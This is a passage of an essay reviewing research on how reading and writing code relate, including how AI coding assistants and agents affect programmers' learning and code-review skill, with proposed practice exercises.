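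The experiment is a limited test of the theory. The students wrote only a few expressions by hand, so the researchers could not tell whether the students had become faster. The experiment also tested only whether reading helps writing. Today's reviewers mostly learned by writing code, so whether writing helps reading matters more for them.

Pennington, Nicolich and Rahm examined the claim more closely in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills* (1995). They built a computer simulation of evaluating and writing LISP instructions, based on Anderson's production rules, to predict how much training in one task should help with the other. When they trained people, the transfer was substantially greater than predicted.

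A final study found evidence that the extra transfer came from facts people learned as they practised, which they could use for either task. Someone who evaluates a lot of expressions might notice, for instance, that `LIST` always keeps its inputs separate, whereas `CONS` merges the first into the second. That would also help them choose between the two functions when writing code.

So the strict version of Anderson's theory underestimates transfer. But it predicts so little transfer between these tasks that people could easily exceed the prediction and still need to practise each task separately. The explanation also suggests that transfer depends on what people think about during practice, so a student who only wants the right answer may learn little that is useful for anything else.

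Facts play a similar role in Anderson's own later work. *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) reports that students who had learned LISP, Prolog or Pascal were little or no faster at writing code in another of these languages, and made about as many errors. Students who moved from Prolog to LISP did read the textbook's explanations of LISP much faster, but only in passages about ideas that the languages share, such as variables and lists. Although they were reading prose rather than code, they had evidently learned concepts from one language that helped them understand another.

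### Reading and writing in programming exams

Most other research on this question uses marks from first-year programming exams. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) analysed the exam answers of 38 students who had just finished a semester of Java. They had to trace code, explain in plain English what code did, and write some. One tracing question used a Java equivalent of `warmest`, including the starting value of zero. The average mark on it was only 32%, although both lists contained positive numbers and so did not trigger the bug.

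Students who read code well also tended to write it well. Their marks for tracing loops accounted for 39% of the variance in their writing marks (how much those marks differed between students), and their marks for explaining code accounted for 31%. Because the two overlap, together they accounted for 46%. Of those 46 percentage points, 15 were unique to tracing, seven were unique to explaining, and 24 were shared. Several later papers quote the 15% and 7% as if they were each skill's whole connection with writing, which makes the connection look much weaker than it was.

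Another exam gives some idea of how large 46% is. In *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills* (2009), Venables, Tan and Lister studied 32 students who each completed three writing tasks. Marks for one of the two tasks that involved loops accounted for 80% of the variance in marks for the other. But marks for those two tasks accounted for only 54% of the variance in marks for the third, which had no loops. Reading therefore predicted writing in Lopez's exam almost as well as writing code with loops predicted writing code without them in this one.

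*Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills* (Lister, Fidge and Teague, 2009) found a similar pattern among 146 Python students who had already done well on some basic questions. The exam had three questions on tracing loops or similar code, four on explaining code, and a code-writing task that asked for the elements occurring exactly twice in a list. The table shows how many students did well on the writing task.

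| Reading questions answered well | Good writers, by tracing score | Good writers, by explaining score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 55% |
| 2 | 53% | 33% |
| 1 | 11% | 27% |
| 0 | 0% | 20% |

However, one student wrote good code despite doing badly at both tracing and explaining, and five explained code better than they traced it. Lister and his co-authors therefore reject the idea that students master one skill before starting on the next. They think most students need a minimal ability to trace and explain code before they can write it systematically, and that the three skills then reinforce one another.

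They also suggest how writing could improve reading. Programmers check whether the code they have just written does what they intended, and may trace it if the output is wrong, so writing a program involves a lot of reading. Even if Anderson is entirely right about use-specificity, someone who spends years writing code will also get years of practice at reading it. The LISP experiments separated the two activities, which ordinary programming combines.

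Venables and colleagues likewise found signs of a threshold. Students who were poor at tracing rarely wrote good code, but among those who could trace reasonably well, tracing scores predicted writing much less well. How well students explained code also depended on the question. Half of them scored only one mark out of four for explaining three lines that swapped two values, while more students got full marks for explaining a longer piece of code that printed the largest of three numbers. Researchers who used only one of these questions could have reached quite different conclusions about how hard code is to explain, depending on which one they chose.

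### Why exam marks cannot show which skill comes first

If students who trace code well also tend to write it well, learning to trace may have helped them write, or learning to write may have helped them trace. They may also simply have studied harder or found programming easier from the start. Each of these can produce the same correlation, and because an exam measures both skills on the same day, the marks don't show which improved first.

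Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, ran into this problem when they tried to confirm Lopez's results with over 600 students on a Python course. They used marks from four exams to measure how well students traced, explained and wrote code, and how well they put jumbled lines of code in order. They then built 458 models, each with different arrows between the four skills, and calculated how well each fitted the marks.

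Across the four exams, 29 models tied for the best fit, and none of them was among the best for more than one exam. Some models had arrows pointing from writing to the other skills, and others had them pointing from the other skills to writing. A simplified version of Lopez's model ranked between 9th and 125th out of the 151 models that put writing last, though some similar models were among the best.

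Fowler and colleagues doubt that more data of this kind would help. Exam marks can show an order between skills when one is almost impossible without the other, as calculus is without algebra, but these four skills are too closely connected for that.

Newar, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction*, tried to find the order with a different statistic. They illustrate it with 100 imaginary students and two skills, A and B:

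| | Has skill B | Lacks skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Has skill A | 45 | 5 |
| Lacks skill A | 20 | 30 |

If the skills were unrelated, the expected number of students with A but not B would be 17.5 (50% × 35% of 100). The actual number is five, and dividing 17.5 by 5 gives a "conviction" of 3.5. For students with B but not A, the expected number is 32.5 and the actual number is 20, which gives a conviction of about 1.6. Because the first conviction is higher, the method treats B as a prerequisite for A.

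Newar and colleagues applied this to four exams taken by more than 600 students. Tracing appeared to be a prerequisite for writing code, explaining it and ordering its lines. Writing appeared to be a prerequisite for explaining when students had to score above the mean to count as having a skill, but not when the cutoff was the median.

However, the statistic has a serious weakness. When two skills are positively correlated, the one that more students have always comes out as the prerequisite. In the example, the correlation reduces both mismatched groups by 12.5 students (from 17.5 to 5 and from 32.5 to 20). This is a larger share of the smaller group, so the conviction is higher in that direction. The result would be the same even if the students had learned A first, or had learned both skills independently and B's questions were easier.

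That could explain much of the result. On most topics, students got higher marks for tracing than for writing. Explaining was harder partly because students had only one attempt and received either full marks or none, while other questions allowed several attempts. The median mark for writing was usually higher than the mean, so using the median reduced the number of students who counted as able to write. This may be why the link between writing and explaining disappeared.

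Newar and colleagues warn that their hierarchy does not show the order in which to teach the skills. Fowler and colleagues recommend experiments that teach groups of students the same skills in different orders. Even four skills can be taught in 24 different orders, so they suggest using an online tutor with many students.

### What happens when beginners practise reading

A few experiments have changed what people practise, though most weren't designed to compare reading code with writing it. Fowler and colleagues describe one by Kumar, in which students took a code-writing test, practised tracing, and then took a second writing test. They did significantly better on the second, especially in using correct syntax. This fits the idea that facts carry over, because anyone who traces code sees a lot of correct syntax. But unless a comparison group spent the time on something else, some of the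 improvement could have come from taking a writing test twice.

In the best-controlled of these experiments, *To Read or to Rotate?* (2021), Endres, Fansher and colleagues randomly assigned 57 students on an introductory programming course to 11 weeks of extra training in either reading prose or spatial reasoning. The reading group practised scanning technical writing for key points, interpreting charts and summarising what they had read, mainly using accessible parts of computer science research papers. The other group practised imagining and rotating objects, which earlier studies had linked to better programming.

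The reading group improved more at programming (p = 0.02) and did particularly well on problems that required tracing code (p = 0.03). The effects were modest (f² = 0.10; by convention, 0.02 is small and 0.15 is medium). So practice at reading text other than code can help with code. But the experiment doesn't show that reading can replace writing code, since both groups were also taking a programming course.

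Xie, Loksa and colleagues (2019), in *A theory of instruction for introductory programming skills*, tested lessons that taught reading and writing in separate steps. Learners first traced code, then practised writing correct syntax, then studied common templates (much like programming plans), and finally used the templates to solve problems. These learners completed more of the exercises, made fewer errors on the final test and understood the code better than learners who had more traditional materials. Only nine novices took part, so the results are promising but preliminary. They also support teaching reading before writing, which is different from teaching only reading.

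Learners who study someone else's code in a worked example, or complete solution, can still misapply it. Anderson describes a student writing her first LISP function with the help of an example that converted Fahrenheit to Celsius. The example contained `(DIFFERENCE TEMP 32)`, in brackets because it was a calculation. The student needed to refer to a variable called `LIST1`, but she copied the brackets and wrote `(LIST1)`, so LISP looked for a function of that name and reported an error. More than half of 38 other students made the same mistake.

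The example helped them start, but they couldn't tell from it which of its features mattered. They learned quickly once they tried writing a function themselves. In the part of the program where this mistake occurred, the median error count fell from three on the first function to zero on the second. Someone who had only read the example might have kept believing that the brackets were always necessary.

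Learners might avoid such mistakes if they explained each part of an example to themselves. Endres and colleagues cite research by Mayer in which people who put technical information into their own words could apply what they learned more broadly. This resembles Pennington's account of transfer, since an explanation is a fact that people can use for more than one purpose.

There is some weak evidence against transfer between reading and writing. Neves and Anderson had people spend ten days giving the reason for each step in finished proofs, in a system resembling logic. This seemed to make them little better at constructing their own proofs, though Anderson concedes that the sample was very small and the assessment informal. Even if the result is correct, it might not be discouraging for reviewers, because they mainly have to judge whether someone else's steps are valid.

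What people practise reading may matter too. Lewis and Anderson taught people to solve puzzles in an adventure game. Those who were told immediately when they made a wrong move learned to make more correct moves, but those who had to discover their mistakes became better at recognising when something had gone wrong. Anderson suggests that people learning to debug may need to work on programs that contain errors. If so, someone who reads a lot of correct code could become fluent at following it without becoming good at finding faults.

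### Experience and skill among professionals

Writing code doesn't seem to keep making people better at reading it throughout a long career. Fregnan's and Baum's experiments on code review found little sign that programmers with long careers had a large advantage, and the best and worst readers of Pennington's cable program were all experienced professionals.

Experience seems to matter more at the beginning. Hansen's participants, most of them fairly new to Python, did better with each additional year of it. Anderson's theory predicts this pattern, because performance tends to speed up according to a power law:

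time = a × (amount of practice)<sup>−b</sup>

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the person and the task. Each doubling of practice reduces the time by the same proportion. If the reduction is 20%, a task that takes 100 seconds after one year of practice would take 80 seconds after two years, 64 after four and 51 after eight. The programmer would then need another eight years to save a further ten seconds. Among people who have all programmed for a long time, differences in ability, motivation and the kind of work they have done can easily obscure the effect of extra practice.

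Years are also a crude measure of practice, because two people with ten years' experience may have done very different work, and one may have moved into management. Direct measures of skill avoid this problem. Anderson and Jeffries studied the errors of over a hundred students in LISP classes and found that the best predictor of a student's errors with one concept was that student's errors with other concepts. Programming experience was related to this general tendency to make errors, but it was not the best predictor. In Oertel's experiment, self-rated proficiency also predicted speed better than years of experience did.

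We would expect someone who does well on one programming test to do well on another, and neither a test score nor a self-rating shows how the person acquired the skill. The weak effect of years of experience also doesn't show that writing code is unimportant. Perhaps people need to write a certain amount of code to read it well, and nearly all professionals passed that point long ago. Studies of professionals could detect such a threshold only if they included people who had written very little code.

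The LISP experiments, exam studies and training experiments all concern students or other beginners, and the relationship between reading and writing may change as people improve. Fowler and colleagues cite one study in which the gap between students' tracing and writing skills had largely disappeared by their second programming course, although two others found strong connections between the skills at that stage. There seems to be no study of experts who learned mainly by reading, and until recently hardly anyone could have become a professional programmer that way.

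## Learning to review when AI writes most of the code

Someone who starts out by directing coding agents has plenty of code to learn from but may not read much of it. They can judge an agent's work by running the program to see whether it does what they asked. If that is all they do, they will practice describing and testing software but get very little practice reading code.

### How often people look at the code

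For *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues recorded the screens of 11 students during two 20-minute programming sessions. In one session, the students used a chat assistant and applied its suggestions themselves. In the other, they used an agent that edited the files directly. Each student worked once on their own project and once on an unfamiliar web application. The researchers divided the sessions into cycles, each running from one prompt to the next, and noted what the students checked in each cycle.

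| What students did | Cycles with the chat assistant | Cycles with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read code in their own project | 73% | 29% |
| Read code in the unfamiliar program | 62% | 34% |
| Looked at the running program (both projects) | 47% | 83% |

With the agent, students most often went straight from the prompt to the running program. Nearly a quarter of their prompts to the chat assistant were questions about how the code worked, compared with only 6% of their prompts to the agent for the unfamiliar program and none for their own projects.

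The percentages for reading code leave out cycles in which students checked nothing, so the share of all cycles that included reading was lower. But the researchers counted looking at a diff, which shows the lines the AI changed, as reading the AI's output and not as reading code. Reviewers mostly read diffs, so the students may have had more relevant practice than the table suggests. The researchers had also asked the students to let the agent make the changes. Still, the difference between the two tools was large and statistically significant, even with so few students.

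Schutz and colleagues compare the two ways of working to Pennington's two models of a program. Students mostly dealt with the code when they used the chat assistant and with what the program did when they used the agent. Pennington's best readers moved back and forth between the two models. Someone who only watches the running program gets no practice at connecting them.

The students also wore headsets that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Their mental load appeared higher with the agent, but the signals were noisy. For one combination of tool and project, the researchers had usable recordings from only three students, so they reported the difference without testing its statistical significance. The study did not measure comprehension, but any extra effort may not have taught the students much about reading code, because the difference was largest when they were writing prompts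 and watching the program.

### What people learn while AI helps them

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured learning directly. They gave 52 programmers, mostly professionals and freelancers, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as printing the time every second while other functions run. Half the programmers could use a chat assistant capable of writing both solutions in full. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code.

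The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was smallest on the questions about reading code and largest on those about debugging. Shen and Tamkin expected this, since both groups had probably read similar amounts of code, but the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. They had not planned this analysis, but the result fits Anderson's view that people mainly get better at what they practise. A learner whose AI-written code always works may learn to follow code without learning to work out why it fails, and reviewers need to do both.

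Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
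| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The first row is encouraging for people who mostly read code. The two highest scorers let the assistant write the code, as the people in the fourth row did, but then questioned it until they understood the result. But two people are too few to establish anything, and everyone chose their own way of working, so the people who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The last row suggests that spending longer on the code doesn't help much if the assistant does the thinking.

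*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite overall result. Access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. But the pattern within the group was similar. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. These people had also chosen how to use the assistant, so neither experiment proves that asking for explanations caused the better scores. But the two results together make it unlikely that AI help always reduces learning.

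Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a more realistic program, an online shop with almost 250 files. They asked 21 students to add customer registration and then customer login. Eleven could use ChatGPT for the first task, but nobody could use AI or the web for the second, which was similar enough for the students to apply what they had learned. After each task, the students sketched how the relevant parts of the program fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions.

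On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehension averaged 0.59 in the group that had used ChatGPT and 0.62 in the group that had not. Only three students completed the second task, and one of them had used ChatGPT for the first. So using ChatGPT made little visible difference, although a study this small could have missed a moderate one.

The researchers then sorted the students by how much they relied on AI to understand the program, plan a change and carry it out. Eight "AI-steered" students, who tended to rely on AI for all three, averaged 0.36 for comprehension. Ten who could understand and plan for themselves, but often needed help to carry out the plan, averaged 0.76. Three who could do everything themselves averaged 0.73.

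These differences are partly circular, because the researchers sorted the students partly by their sketches and answers. Three of the eight AI-steered students had no access to AI in the experiment, so using it that day can't explain their poor comprehension. The group of ten is more informative. They understood the program about as well as the self-sufficient students, but only three finished the first task and none finished the second. Evidently, people can understand a program without being fluent enough to change it. But these students had written code before, so the result doesn't show that someone who hadn't could understand the program as well.

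Neither of these experiments with programmers tested what people remembered after the session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 students at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The students had half an hour to complete three short functions in C, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI features turned off. They answered the same ten questions from memory straight afterwards and 48 hours later.

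| | With ChatGPT | With Google |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Score for recall, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Score for recall, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code, immediately | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code, after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |

The students who had used ChatGPT knew less than the Google group at the end of the session but didn't forget significantly faster, which suggests that the difference arose while they were working. The Google group had spent longer on the tasks, an average of 24 minutes against 16, so the extra time may explain part of their advantage, as in Oertel's experiment. Answering the questions once may have helped both groups remember the answers two days later.

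The quiz mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions. A low score could mean that a student had learned less about programming, or only that they remembered less about three small functions, which would matter much less to a future reviewer.

None of these experiments with programmers asked anyone to review a change, and two days is a short time to judge a skill that takes years to develop. Early differences may not last. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), people who had used ChatGPT or Google at first did better on questions of knowledge and understanding than those who had used an electronic textbook, but the advantage had disappeared three weeks later. A disadvantage could also fade, or it could grow if people kept handing the same kind of work to AI.

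### Whether reviewing gets worse when writing stops

Many experienced programmers worry more about losing the skills they have than about learning new ones. The software developer Christian Ekrem uses two analogies to make this case in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it* (2026). He imagines the guitarist John Scofield giving up the guitar, telling other people what to play, and claiming that his musicianship was still improving. He also imagines an author who stops writing and only gives feedback on prose written by others, mostly AI, and he expects the author's own writing to decline steadily.

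It probably would, but that is a claim about writing. To support the title of his article, Ekrem would need to show that the guitarist would also get worse at hearing wrong notes, or the author at spotting bad sentences. People who no longer face the difficulties of writing may forget what to look for, and people who no longer solve problems may think of fewer alternatives when judging someone else's solution. But Ekrem offers no data, and if reading and writing are as separate as Anderson believed, a programmer could get worse at writing code without getting worse at reading it.

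Ekrem's second argument doesn't depend on the analogies. He suspects that people who say they review all their AI-written code don't read half of it. If so, they are giving up practice at reading as well as writing, and that alone could make them worse reviewers. *The Vibe Paradox* gives this some support, although its participants were students, not professional reviewers.

Others think that reviewing AI's work can be part of a programmer's training. For *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Adrian Harwood, who leads research software engineering at the University of Manchester. Harwood says part of the job is now teaching junior engineers to "police the tool" by checking its output and working out why a particular choice might be bad. His juniors never do a project alone, and senior engineers review their code and point out problems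 the juniors are too inexperienced to see.

Harwood has no measurements either, and his juniors do more than review code. They also work on software alongside experts who correct them, much as Naur thought newcomers could acquire a program's theory by working with people who already had it. If the juniors become good reviewers, being corrected may have helped them as much as reading code. Someone working alone who approves an agent's changes may never find out what they missed.

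To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to measure how well the same people review code before and after some months of not writing any. Most of the evidence people cite doesn't make that comparison. For example, *Agents That Teach* (2026) says there are signs that AI is eroding skills such as reading code and debugging, and cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But that experiment measured how much people learned about an unfamiliar library in about an hour, not whether they lost skills they already had.

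*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time. The engineers reported a modest shift towards checking work, which could mean they were getting more practice at reviewing, but the study covered their perceptions, not how well they reviewed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer users practised in a different style from earlier ones, but could not establish that AI was the cause.

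*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes work by Joyner's team, which draws on studies of aviation automation to distinguish three problems. People may accept a machine's output without checking it, become less watchful while monitoring the machine, or lose a skill they no longer use. The first two can make someone review badly even if their skill is intact. A team could address those problems by changing how people work, but lost skill would require retraining.

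The comparison with flying is also weaker for reading code than for writing it. A programmer who always uses an agent gets no practice at writing code, just as a pilot who always uses the autopilot gets none at flying by hand, but the programmer can still read code every day.

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) points out that people may be unaware of how much skill they have lost, and that professionals often play the loss down. It also identifies continuing to practice a skill after first mastering it as an important protection against losing it. If this applies to code, programmers may not be able to tell whether their own skill is fading, but a veteran who stops writing code after 15 years should be at less risk of losing the skill than someone who stops after one.

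### Sketching a solution and predicting output

If people learn mainly from what they do and think about, a reviewer could learn more from the same code by doing more with it. Suppose an agent has written this Python function to show a customer's most recent orders:

```
def latest(orders, n):
    return orders[-n:]
```

The expression `orders[-n:]` means the part of the list that starts `n` places from the end. If the orders are 4, 0 and 6, then `latest(orders, 2)` returns 0 and 6.

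Before opening the change, a reviewer could read only the request and write down what a good solution should do. The function should return the last two orders when asked for two, probably all three when asked for five and only three exist, and an empty list when asked for none. The reviewer then checks the code against these expectations. The first two cases work, but when asked for none, the function returns every order the customer has made, because Python treats −0 as 0, the start of the list.

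This gives reviewers practice at comparing the solution they expected with the actual one, as experienced reviewers do. They also have to come up with the cases themselves, which is harder than agreeing with someone else's. Alakmeh and colleagues recommend that junior developers draft a plan before they consult AI, and Schutz and colleagues suggest that agents should sometimes ask developers to predict a change before the agent makes it. Neither team tested its suggestion. Reviewers may become attached to their own solution and object to a good alternative, so sketching the required behaviour may be safer than sketching the code.

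Predicting output is a smaller exercise. The reviewer chooses an input, traces the code to work out the result, writes it down and then runs the program. The reviewer practises tracing and gets an accurate answer within seconds. The students in *The Vibe Paradox* looked at the running program in most of their cycles with the agent. If they had written down a prediction first, each look would have tested whether they understood the code.

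How much a reviewer learns depends heavily on the input they choose. Trying `latest(orders, 2)` will confirm what they already believed, but if they try zero, expecting an empty list, and get three orders, they have found a bug and learned something about Python that applies to other programs. Kumar's experiment with tracing practice is one reason to expect some benefit. But nobody can trace a change of several thousand lines, so a reviewer would have to pick the few functions most likely to surprise them.

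### Explaining the code before accepting it

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an "Explanation Gate", a tool that makes people explain AI-written code. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of short programming courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. One group wrote code by hand, another used AI freely, and a third used AI with the Explanation Gate.

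The gate worked like this:

1. When a participant tried to insert two or more lines of code at once, or at least 50 characters, a window blocked the change and asked them to explain in their own words why the code worked.
2. A second language model scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Restating the code earned 1, and explaining how its parts worked together earned 3, the pass mark.
3. If the score was too low, the model asked two or three guiding questions without giving the answer, and the participant tried again.

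Both groups with AI produced programs that worked about equally well. Then everyone had 30 minutes to do a maintenance task without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had explained the code.

This is a large difference, and because the researchers assigned people to the groups, curiosity or ability is less likely to explain it than in Shen and Tamkin's comparison of working styles. But the gate made participants put the logic into words, gave them feedback, and kept them from rushing on, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. The session lasted two hours, so the experiment also doesn't show whether people became better at understanding other programs later.

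An explanation can pass without being good enough for a review. "The function starts `n` places from the end of the list, so it returns the last `n` orders" would probably earn a 3 as an explanation of why `latest` works, but it is wrong when `n` is zero. In Sankaranarayanan's scheme, only scores of 4 and 5 required people to consider unusual cases or limitations. A reviewer using this method should probably aim for a 4 or 5 and ask when the explanation would stop being true.

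Learners also have to explain code themselves. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, examined 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that AI explanations were often inaccurate or unclear. They also cite evidence that students prefer such explanations to their own. Models have improved since then, but even a perfect AI explanation gives the learner no practice at explaining code. A sensible order would be to explain the code first and then ask a model to criticise the explanation.

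### Hunting planted errors

Ordinary code review gives reviewers poor feedback. A reviewer who misses a bug may hear about it months later or not at all, and one who approves a correct change learns little about whether they would have caught an error. If errors are planted in the code, someone knows where they are and can tell the reviewer right away which ones they missed.

This practice would exercise the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind. It also follows Anderson's suggestion that people learning to debug may need to work on programs that contain errors. But Oertel's experiment and the review experiments used planted errors to measure what people understood, not to train them, so the results don't show how much anyone would improve or whether the improvement would carry over to real bugs.

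Some errors would teach more than others. In `latest`, changing `-n` to `n` makes the function skip the first `n` orders instead of returning the last `n`, and anyone who tries a few examples will notice. A harder exercise would start with a correct version:

```
def latest(orders, n):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return orders[-n:]
```

Deleting the two middle lines leaves a function that looks complete. To find the error, the learner has to think of a case that the code no longer handles. Teams could also use bugs from their own history, which would be more realistic than random changes and might teach newcomers about the program.

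A learner who knows that every exercise contains an error will keep looking until they find one, which is unlike real reviewing. Some exercises should contain no error, so that the learner also has to decide when to stop. The results of Lewis and Anderson's game suggest it may be better to reveal the answer only after the learner has made a serious attempt.

### Following an expert's gaze

Learners can also see where experts look. For *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of experts reading two medium-sized programs, then displayed them in the code editor for novices working on the same programs. In an experiment with 40 novices, those who saw the display went through the files in an order closer to the experts'. They also seemed to need less time and mental effort.

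Two earlier experiments that Kuang and colleagues cite had positive results with much smaller programs. Bednarik's team guided 30 students with eye movements based on a theory of comprehension. Cheng's team showed 39 people where others had looked during code review, which made reviewing more efficient.

Showing learners an expert's eye movements would teach them where to look and in what order, which matters most in large programs. But it wouldn't show them what the expert was thinking. An expert may glance at `orders[-n:]` and immediately wonder what happens when `n` is zero, while a novice whose eyes follow the same path sees only a correct-looking line. Learners would probably need to hear the expert's reasons too.

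A learner might also come to depend on the display, as drivers do on a navigation system, and struggle without it. The method requires an expert to have read the code first, and with AI-written code there may be no such expert yet. It therefore seems better suited to introducing newcomers to the stable parts of a program than to reviewing new changes.

### Writing selected parts by hand

People who accept part of Ekrem's argument could write some code themselves and leave the rest to agents. Writing code makes people choose between possible solutions, and when their choice doesn't work, they have to find out why. Shen and Tamkin think these experiences helped the people without AI. The seven AI users who asked only about concepts also wrote their own code and fixed their own errors. They averaged 65% on the quiz and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant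 write everything.

Developers also have to choose which parts to write themselves. Schutz and colleagues suggest letting agents handle routine edits but having them wait when a change affects an idea central to the program, so that the developer can predict the change or make it first. In the shop, the developer might write the rules for discounts or refunds and leave the layout of the order page to the agent. Alakmeh and colleagues similarly recommend that developers hand over only well-defined steps, after making a plan and deciding how to check the result. Neither suggestion has been tested. Both would keep the developer involved in the decisions a reviewer most needs to understand, but would provide less practice with ordinary code, which also contains many bugs.

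Someone who wants to become a better reviewer, and not only to understand one program, could write the kinds of code they find hardest to review, even if an agent could do it faster. They could then compare their version with the agent's. This would show them alternatives they hadn't considered, and if they had made mistakes, they would know to look for them in later reviews.

People may not do this without encouragement. Balepur and colleagues found that students preferred coding agents for their speed and ease of use, even though the students reported understanding their code less well. A team that wants its reviewers to keep writing code would probably have to set aside time for it.
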